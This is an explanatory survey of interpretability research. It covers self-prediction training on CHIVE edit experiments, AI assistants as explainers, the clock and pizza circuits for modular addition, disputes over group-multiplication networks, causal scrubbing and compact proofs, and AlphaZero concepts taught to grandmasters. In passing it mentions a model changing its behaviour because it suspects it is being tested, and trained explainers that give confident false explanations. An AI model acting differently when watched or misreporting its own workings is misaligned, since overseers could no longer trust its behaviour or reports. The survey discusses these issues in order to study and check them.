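CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed two models their own earlier responses along with a claim about an edit, and trained them to answer "yes" or "no". Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 claims that Opus had investigated. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B was trained on about 40,000 claims that it had investigated itself.

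The researchers then tested both models on a task neither had been trained for. The prompt contained a hint, either a user's opinion about who was to blame in a personal dispute or a suggested answer to an exam question ("A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)"). The model had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint. The accuracies below are calculated from Karvonen and colleagues' published error rates. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

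| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam answer | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam answer | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in every case, whereas earlier work had usually shown improvement only on new versions of the training task. The larger model still answered "yes" far too rarely, and it ranked the claims better than its yes-or-no answers suggest. On new CHIVE investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus.

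A model that predicts itself well might have privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen, and then both on the same claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Both had probably learned general patterns in the subject model's behaviour, which an outsider could also learn. However, Li and colleagues did find privileged access with the same two models in the narrower hint task, and Karvonen and colleagues can't explain the difference.

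Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues gave the explanations to five other language models and checked whether they improved predictions about new edits. The weakest of these models predicted better with the explanations, but the strongest predicted worse than they did with the transcript alone. The explanations contained confident claims that specific edits would change the behaviour, and many of these claims were wrong. The strongest models already predicted well, so convincing false explanations could reduce their accuracy more.

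### An AI assistant as the reader

If a good explanation is one that improves predictions, its reader doesn't have to be a person. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay on LessWrong, argues for training specialised AI assistants to understand other models. Researchers would train an assistant on large amounts of data from a task that requires some knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the results of interventions. With enough data and computing power, the assistant would learn much more about the network than a person could.

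People would then need a way to extract this knowledge. The essay's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. Its encoder compresses activations into a short list of concepts, and its decoder answers questions about the model's behaviour using only that list. The list is valuable because people can inspect it. Researchers could also reward an assistant when its answers help a person make correct predictions, using another language model in place of the person to make training affordable.

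*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE for a related kind of training. An "observer" reads a conversation with Qwen3.6-27B and predicts how often a behaviour will occur after an edit, which takes more precision than a yes-or-no answer. The training set contains 4,520 such questions.

The essay's proposal has an advantage over asking a judge whether an explanation sounds good, because the network's behaviour can prove a prediction wrong. But a person who relies on an assistant still has to trust that its explanations reflect whatever it uses to make its predictions. Karvonen and colleagues' results show that predictions and explanations don't always improve together, since training on the same investigations reliably improved the models' yes-or-no predictions but not their explanations. The choice of stand-in reader also affects the scores. If they had scored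 the explanations only with weak readers, the explanations would have looked helpful.

The person also has to trust that if predictions are good in cases people can check, they will be good in cases people can't, such as whether a model changed its behaviour because it suspected it was being tested. With a list of concepts, somebody or something also has to label each concept correctly, which has the same problems as labelling SAE features. The essay suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test themselves. A person could then check a sample of the assistant's work, but not the understanding behind it.

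Some of that understanding may never be put into words for the person. When Karvonen and colleagues restored the claims they had filtered out, the trained models slightly outperformed Opus, mainly on claims with vague mechanisms. On those claims, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.848 against 0.822 for Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B had 0.852 against 0.811. The models may have learned regularities that nobody has named, or only a good sense of which behaviours are unstable, and their one-word answers are not enough to tell which.

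## Networks that do modular arithmetic, and explanations checked by proof

Some computations are awkward to describe in words but easy to state in mathematics. The best-studied example comes from a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. Addition modulo p works the same way with any whole number p in place of 12. Researchers know the correct answer to every such sum, but they have disagreed about how networks compute it.

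### Adding with waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

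The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues found that the network learns to place them on circles. It represents a number a by cos wa and sin wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is the number of times the wave repeats between 0 and p. This network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The attention and MLP layers then combine the waves for the two inputs, using two identities from school trigonometry:

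cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, the network gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc

A cosine is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. Because p is prime, that happens only when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. The network doesn't need a separate step to wrap totals around, because adding p to a total adds k full turns to the angle.

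Suppose p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, w is about 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.223 and −0.975 for 5, and −0.901 and −0.434 for 4. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223, and the second gives a sine of 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975, which match the values for 2. The table shows the score of every candidate for this wave and two others.

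| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With one wave, the nearest wrong answers score 0.62. The other waves give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding all the waves gives the right answer a much larger lead.

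An explainer that looks for what the most activating inputs have in common would struggle here. In the network for p = 113, the wave cos wa with k = 42 is highest at 0, 35, 43, 70 and 78. Each of these numbers multiplied by 42 is within 2 of a multiple of 113. That is already a mathematical description, and the numbers share no everyday property.

Nanda and colleagues gave several kinds of evidence for their account. A weighted sum of the five waves explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with a single value of k explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values increased the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 3 per cent. Removing any one of the five waves from the output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except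 the five waves reduced it by 70 per cent.

They could also follow the circuit during training. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated this kind of tracking most completely.

### The clock and the pizza

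Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks can do modular addition in different ways. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and a second method the pizza. Both start by placing the numbers on circles. The clock then adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs' sines and cosines. The pizza averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

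The pizza's score for a candidate c has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The right answer still gets the highest score, but its score now depends on how far apart the inputs are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 and the right answer to 6 + 3 scores only 0.22, although both answers are 2.

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed regardless of the input. Both added modulo 59. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs, as the pizza formula predicts. Changing one input slightly also affected the scores in almost the same way as changing the other (a similarity of 99.4 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the standard network). The clock formula doesn't have this symmetry. When the researchers kept one circle at a time, the pizza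 formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores.

The clock formula explained about 75 per cent of the same variance, even though it describes the wrong method. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence for a formula unless researchers compare it with that of a plausible rival.

The pizza method works poorly when two inputs are on opposite sides of a circle, because their midpoint is near the centre. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one can be close together on another. Accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

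These results are consistent with Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network, since the standard transformer in the comparison also used the clock. But the method depended on the network's design, and networks switched from the pizza to the clock as Zhong and colleagues increased the role of attention. Many networks used neither. Of the one-layer networks that solved the task perfectly, 34 per cent had circular embeddings, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of the deeper ones. Zhong and colleagues found lines and three-dimensional curves in some of the others and left them for later study.

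McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argued that the clock and the pizza carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm is an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number from 0 to 34 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. A prime such as 59 can't be split into equal classes, so the network uses approximate ones. In one pizza network, a group of neurons used a wave that repeats 15 times across the 59 numbers, or once every 3.93 numbers, so a neuron in that group that is strongly active at one number is also strongly active four places away. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one.

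After McCracken and colleagues reordered the inputs, pizza neurons looked the same as simpler ones. One description might therefore cover many networks, which makes the diversity of methods less discouraging. But the clock and the pizza still respond differently to the distance between the inputs, and anyone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong needs to know which method it uses.

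### Two accounts of group multiplication

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of items with a rule for combining any two of them. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to combine rearrangements and proposed a general version of the clock algorithm.

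In their account, the network represents each rearrangement a by a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers. It multiplies the matrices for the two inputs and gives each candidate answer c the score

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr (the trace) is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For the right answer, everything cancels and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the formula becomes 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is the clock's score.

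Chughtai and colleagues found that two such matrix representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in one network's output scores and almost all of the variance in its embeddings. They could also recover the entries of the product matrix from the activations. Removing the directions for the more important product matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks trained from different random starting points often used different representations, so the researchers concluded that the general method was universal but the particular circuits were not.

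Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the neurons work with cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place. They found no evidence that the hidden layer multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is the single number 1 or −1.

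In their account, each input contributes a number to a neuron, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the neuron's coset. If the neuron is active, the combined rearrangement must be outside that coset. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of object and place hold is enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements. This description is closer to ordinary language than the one with matrices because it refers to objects and their positions. That makes it easier to understand, but isn't evidence that it is true.

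Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks trained on S5. Changing the sign of both inputs' contributions left accuracy at 100 per cent, because numbers that cancelled before still cancelled. Changing only one sign reduced accuracy to 0 per cent. They also replaced each ReLU, which discards negative values, with an absolute value. If a neuron distinguishes zero from other values, an absolute value should work better, and the average loss did fall from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. They argued that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

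They also argued that most of Chughtai and colleagues' evidence fitted both accounts. For instance, the output scores would also match the matrix formula if the network were counting the cosets shared by the candidate and the true answer. The two teams disagreed even though they had the same small networks, complete data and a well-understood area of mathematics.

### Exchanging activations that should be equivalent

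Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a stricter kind of intervention, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher first uses the explanation to state which inputs should produce the same value at each point in the network. The researcher then replaces activations at those points with activations from other inputs that should produce the same value there. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

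Suppose someone claims that the final hidden activation in a network for p = 7 depends only on the answer. Then the activations for 5 + 4, 6 + 3 and 1 + 1 should be interchangeable, because all three answers are 2. That is true of an ideal clock. It is false of a pizza with one circle, where the right answer's score depends on the distance between the inputs:

| Pairs whose answer is 2 | Score of the right answer |
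|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 and 5 + 4 | 0.90 |
| 0 + 2 and 2 + 0 | 0.62 |
| 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 | 0.22 |

The average over the seven pairs is 0.64. If the test shuffles the activations among the pairs, 6 + 3 might get the activation from 1 + 1 and score 1.00, while 1 + 1 might drop to 0.22. The average is still 0.64, and the average loss doesn't change either, since every pair has the same right answer. The false explanation passes the test because the gains and losses cancel. Comparing the outputs for each input separately would reveal the error.

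A related test measures how well a circuit works alone. Researchers disable everything outside it and call the circuit faithful if the network still behaves normally. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six choices in the design of such a test:

- the size of the parts, from whole attention heads and MLPs to individual neurons or features
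- whether to change a part's output everywhere or only along particular connections
- the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, noise or the value from another input
- whether to change every token position or only some
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

Each of the earlier circuit studies that they compared differed from all the others in at least one of these choices.

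Suppose a component outside the circuit always outputs a number close to 10, and later layers rely on receiving it. Replacing the output with zero breaks the network, so the circuit looks incomplete, but replacing it with its average changes almost nothing, so the same circuit looks faithful. Both results are correct. Using zero tests whether the network needs the component at all, while using the average tests whether it needs the variation in the component's output. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless we know which replacement was used, and scores from different studies may not be comparable.

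### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

The checks above replace the unexplained part of a network with typical values or values from other inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes the worst case for that part. Its program examines the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy, using the explanation to take shortcuts. A false explanation can lower this minimum but can't make it wrong, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the explanation. This would be useful if the explainer were a language model or an agent.

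One way to build such a proof is to start with an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then prove a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from it. Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over every other answer. If the program can prove that the real network's lead is at most 3 points smaller, the real network must also be right. If it can only prove that the lead is at most 6 points smaller, it can't count that input as correct, even if the real network gets it right. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs that the program can count as correct.

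The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the network's exact accuracy and needs no explanation of how the network works, but it is far too long for any practical model. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof that guarantees nearly the same accuracy. The method therefore assesses both the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation (*Evaluating Explanations*, 2025).

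Gross and colleagues tested this on 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no MLP. The head gives more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step of 1, and copies what it attends to. They tried 102 proof strategies, including these four:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
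|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat attention and copying separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof skips most of the 16.8 million possible inputs and checks only those with at most three different numbers. The network's structure ensures that if it is right on the relevant inputs of this kind, it is also right on those with more different numbers. The third proof uses the finding that the head gives little attention to numbers well below the largest. It groups these smaller numbers together instead of checking them one by one, and assumes that the head copies whichever would do the most to make the answer wrong.

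The refinement shows how understanding can improve a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The program must find the lowest possible total of several quantities. If it minimises each one separately, it may combine values that could never occur together. The researchers knew that some quantities hardly vary with certain inputs, so they separated the stable part from the small variation and applied the worst case only to the variation. This doubled the guarantee for about the same amount of computation.

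Some of the other strategies keep only the effect of a number's size on attention and treat the rest of the attention pattern as error. When the researchers compared such proofs of equal length across networks, guarantees tended to be tighter where this description left out less. We would expect this if the guarantee measures how faithful the explanation is. The evidence is only suggestive, because the amount left out explained about 41 per cent of the variation in tightness even for the strategy with the clearest trend.

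### What proofs revealed about the group networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied compact proofs to the dispute about S5. They found structure that both teams had missed. The most common representation has five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and the matrix for each rearrangement reorders these vectors. Each input weight gives the position of one of the vectors along a fixed direction after the matrix is applied.

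This structure reconciles what the two teams saw. The weights are built from matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues observed. They also take the same value throughout a coset, as Stander and colleagues observed, because every rearrangement in the coset sends the vector to the same place. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they have this structure. The earlier accounts lacked a precise description of how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

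The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one representation much more often than another with matrices of the same size. Each representation needs a set of vectors, and a complete circuit needs one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors in the set. The more common representation needs only 5 vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

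Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and compared three proofs.

| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| New account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The average was 50.4 per cent, but the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. When the researchers examined the failures, they found that many of those networks lacked the structure they had described. Some, for example, had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. The failed proofs exposed gaps in the researchers' understanding, whereas Gross and colleagues say their proofs produced no qualitatively new insights.

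Wu and colleagues don't treat the coset account's result of 0 per cent as decisive. The account's supporters hadn't specified everything that a proof requires, such as the exact output weights, so Wu and colleagues had to write the proof for them and assume the worst about whatever was missing. They accept that some of these assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. A guarantee of zero may only mean that nobody has found a good proof, although a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation.

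They found the reverse with causal interventions. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as the originals. The successful interventions had therefore given the coset account only weak support, though a failed intervention can be strong evidence against an explanation.

### Why proofs remain limited to small networks

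The main obstacle is that small errors add up when a proof has to allow for the worst case. In the networks Gross and colleagues studied, a simple approximation of the whole attention calculation had a small error. But when a proof that needed less computation approximated each matrix in that calculation separately, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee was worthless. An error of 5 per cent at each of 50 steps could grow to a factor of 11 if every error were in the same direction. Most of the errors might cancel in practice, but a proof has to give a reason why they must, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable one.

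They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case. This might work for larger networks, but it would lose the certainty that distinguishes a proof from other tests. Proofs also need a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "find the largest number" but not for "give honest medical advice". The proofs described here also rely on explanations that took researchers a lot of work, even for networks with a single layer.

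### A curve that counts characters

Geometry is also useful for describing parts of much larger models, though without a proof. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. If a line holds 45 characters and 38 are already full, a word of nine characters won't fit. The model isn't given these counts and has to compute them from tokens of different lengths.

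The researchers found that the model represents the number of characters so far on the current line as a position on a curve in a space of only a few dimensions. The curve is a simple manifold, a shape that looks straight or flat up close but can bend overall. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the end of the line is near. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in roughly perpendicular directions, so that a simple boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

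Each feature is active over a range of character counts, so a typical label such as "about 40 characters into the line" would accurately describe one. But explaining the comparison with such labels takes a long list of interactions between features, whereas the geometric account takes one rotation. An explainer that labels features one at a time could get high scores for every label and still miss how the model decides to start a new line.

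Gurnee and colleagues supported their account by intervening on the curve, but they have no guarantee like those for the small networks. Line breaking is also unusually easy to study, because researchers can count the characters themselves and know which quantity to look for. The positions on the curve represent something people already have a word for, so we learn more from this example about the limits of feature labels than about whether models have alien concepts.

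## Teaching people a machine's concepts: AlphaZero's chess and invented words

A program that plays chess better than any person may use distinctions that people have never made and have no words for. Researchers can still teach such a distinction through examples and test whether the learner can use it. If studying the examples helps someone predict the program's moves in new positions, that person has learned something true about the program, even if nobody can put it into words.

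In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. (The journal *PNAS* published a version in 2025.) Earlier researchers had tested AlphaZero's layers for chess concepts that people already use. Schut and colleagues looked for ones that people don't use and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

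### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The search uses these to explore possible continuations and produces one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept is more present in the preferred line than in the rejected ones, or less present if the aim is to avoid something. They also assume that the concept is a direction in activation space.

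They looked for new concepts in difficult positions, which they found by keeping those where two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training, both stronger than any person, disagreed about the best move. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same study, Schut (2025) reports that 1,308 games yielded 3,974 such positions.

For each position, the researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest entries (measured by adding up their absolute values) that satisfies

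v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is an activation from the preferred line and z⁻ is the activation at the same depth in a rejected line. The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present. Keeping the total small pushes most entries of v to zero, which removes irrelevant information. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so in practice the method has to require some minimum gap between the two sides.

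Suppose each activation has three numbers. The preferred line gives (3, 1, 2) and then (4, 1, 0), and the rejected line gives (1, 2, 2) and then (2, 0, 0). Compared with the rejected line, the preferred line's first number is 2 higher both times, its second is 1 lower and then 1 higher, and its third is the same. With a minimum gap of 1, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which uses only the first number.

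Schut and colleagues checked the method on concepts that people had already labelled. In cases they hadn't used to find the vectors, the condition held 92 per cent of the time for puzzles sorted by strategic theme and 76 per cent for concepts taken from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. They also found that pushing the network's activations towards the vector for a theme could make it solve more of that theme's puzzles, which is evidence that the network uses these directions.

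### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the vectors fitted only one position or represented something players already knew. The researchers therefore tested whether each concept could help another network. They collected positions that illustrate the concept. The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained the student to match AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

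Schut and colleagues also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one. Students trained on positions illustrating a concept learned to handle new examples of it much faster than those trained on random positions. They report that 97.6 per cent of the concepts were filtered out at this stage, but they attribute this to the rule for choosing the student, so the figure doesn't estimate how many concepts are unteachable.

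The researchers then compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games, running both sets through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, although the positions themselves were about equally varied. For each concept, they tried to rebuild its vector from the main directions in each set of activations and calculated

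novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a concept if this was positive however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1 per cent.

This filter is reasonable, but it measures how people play, as AlphaZero's network represents it, rather than what they know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up in games. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's own games, which might make them easier to rebuild from those games whether or not they are new to people.

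The method produces no written description of a concept. Schut argues that any description would make a concept sound familiar, because it would have to use existing words. The thesis instead links each new concept to human concepts that tend to occur in the same positions, much as one might explain the Dutch word *gezellig* through "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth". But the resulting map contains 29 per cent of all possible links, so a typical concept is linked to far too many others for the links to define it.

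### Testing four grandmasters

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, though their published scores are anonymous. Each worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first tried the puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The players never saw a label for any concept.

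The numbers of puzzles in this table follow from the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +1 |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and only then retreated to the same square. Players have long used bishops to provoke weaknesses, but it was surprising that this weakness allowed White, in one continuation, to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and then calmly go on developing. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster solved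 none of the concept's four puzzles before studying them and two of four new ones afterwards.

Another concept involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material. Before studying, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle for this concept but missed some of the ideas behind it. In a later puzzle, the same player considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues conclude that the player hadn't learned the concept.

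### What the scores can show

All four players improved, from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. But there was no control group, and no player took a second test on concepts they hadn't studied. Schut acknowledges that the players may have learned something more general, such as how to look for the kind of move an engine would play. Schut doubts that this effect was large, because top players already work with engines constantly, and adds that such learning would be useful anyway. But it wouldn't show that the players had learned the concepts. The test with student networks did have a control, because some of the networks were trained on random positions. A similar control for grandmasters could have some of them study random positions from AlphaZero's games.

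The two tests also used different puzzles. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but with only four per concept at each stage, the later ones could well have been easier. Player 1 scored zero on the first test and could not have done worse on the second, so part of that player's gain may be a return to a more typical result.

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. Schut gives a standard error of 0.12 and calls the gain statistically significant. That standard error can't be right if each change is a whole number of puzzles, because these results would then give a standard error of at least 0.32. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

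Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of learning. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. In one drawn position, AlphaZero forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to go wrong. A player could understand AlphaZero's reasoning and still have good reason to play a different move.

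The study makes it plausible that AlphaZero has some concepts that people don't normally use but can learn. The players described certain ideas as new or unnatural, which adds some support. Most of the examples, though, combine or prioritise familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. AlphaZero gives more weight to space and active pieces and less to material than human players do, and it switches between the two sides of the board more readily. These examples are new chess knowledge, but they aren't evidence of alien concepts, which people couldn't express at all.

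Schut and colleagues designed their search to find concepts within human reach. They discarded every concept that the student network couldn't learn, and looked only for concepts that correspond to single directions. The study therefore couldn't have found concepts beyond human reach, or shown how many of them AlphaZero has.

People may also learn from a superhuman program without anyone extracting its concepts. According to Bau Lab's *Week 10*, university course notes, Shin and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. Move quality improved after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also tried more new moves, and new moves became associated with better play. This evidence comes from many more people than the chess study, but it can't show that AlphaGo caused the change or identify what the players learned. It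 does suggest another control for the chess study, in which players would only watch AlphaZero's games for the same amount of time.

### Inventing words

Grandmasters can pick up a pattern from a few positions, so Schut and colleagues didn't need a language for AlphaZero's concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words to discuss such concepts with language models. They assume that human and machine concepts differ, even when they seem the same. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give its concept a new name, such as "sentiment-M", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

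A successful word is also specific enough to inform and general enough to reuse. "Thing" conveys very little, while a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would almost never be useful. People can also combine a word with others, for example to ask for a response that is good by the machine's standards but short.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe anything if the description is long enough. But they argue that long descriptions are impractical, and ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". Their argument is weaker than their title, because it supports inventing words for convenience but doesn't show that ordinary language is unable to express what a model computes.

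Their method adds one new word w to a model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding. The training data consist of prompts x that contain the word, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Training looks for the embedding E that minimises

average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where the loss L rewards the model for favouring the preferred response over the rejected one. Everything else in the model stays fixed. If a prompt doesn't contain the new word, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

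In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Google's Gemma model to ensure that its responses were between 400 and 600 words long, or between 600 and 1,000. They trained a new word to replace "ensure", using responses of the right length as the preferred ones. On new instructions, Gemma never met the length requirement when the prompt used "ensure", but met it much more often when the prompt used the new word.

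Another word was meant to make responses more varied. The researchers had a stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, write several different responses to each instruction, and trained the new word to favour each response over the one before it. They tested it on a guessing game in which one number from 1 to 9 is correct. Random guessing finds the number 69 per cent of the time within 10 attempts and more than 99 per cent within 40. Gemma nearly always guesses 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20 per cent even after 100 attempts. With the new word, its guesses varied more and its chance of success rose substantially.

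### Learning a word from the model

Length and variety are concepts people already have, so these two experiments taught the model, not the user. Hewitt and colleagues also tried the other direction, with a word for the kind of response that Gemma scores highly. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.

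Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this new sense. When asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma often scored refusals lowest, so the word seems to have captured part of its scoring. The word also worked with "not", although the training prompts hadn't used it that way. Across 50 responses of each kind, Gemma's scores averaged 3.8 out of 5 for "good" and 3.2 for "not good".

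The difference is modest, and only Gemma scored the responses. No person had to learn what the word meant. Researchers could test whether people can learn it by showing them example responses written with the word and asking them to predict Gemma's scores for new ones. People might find that Gemma gives higher scores to rich language and lower scores to refusals. If so, two ordinary phrases would explain much of the new word's meaning.

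A trained word can also control a model without naming anything that the model normally uses. Makelov and colleagues found the same problem with patched directions. Hewitt and colleagues say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They count a word as successful if people can use it to communicate something useful, which is a different standard from faithfulness and easier to test.

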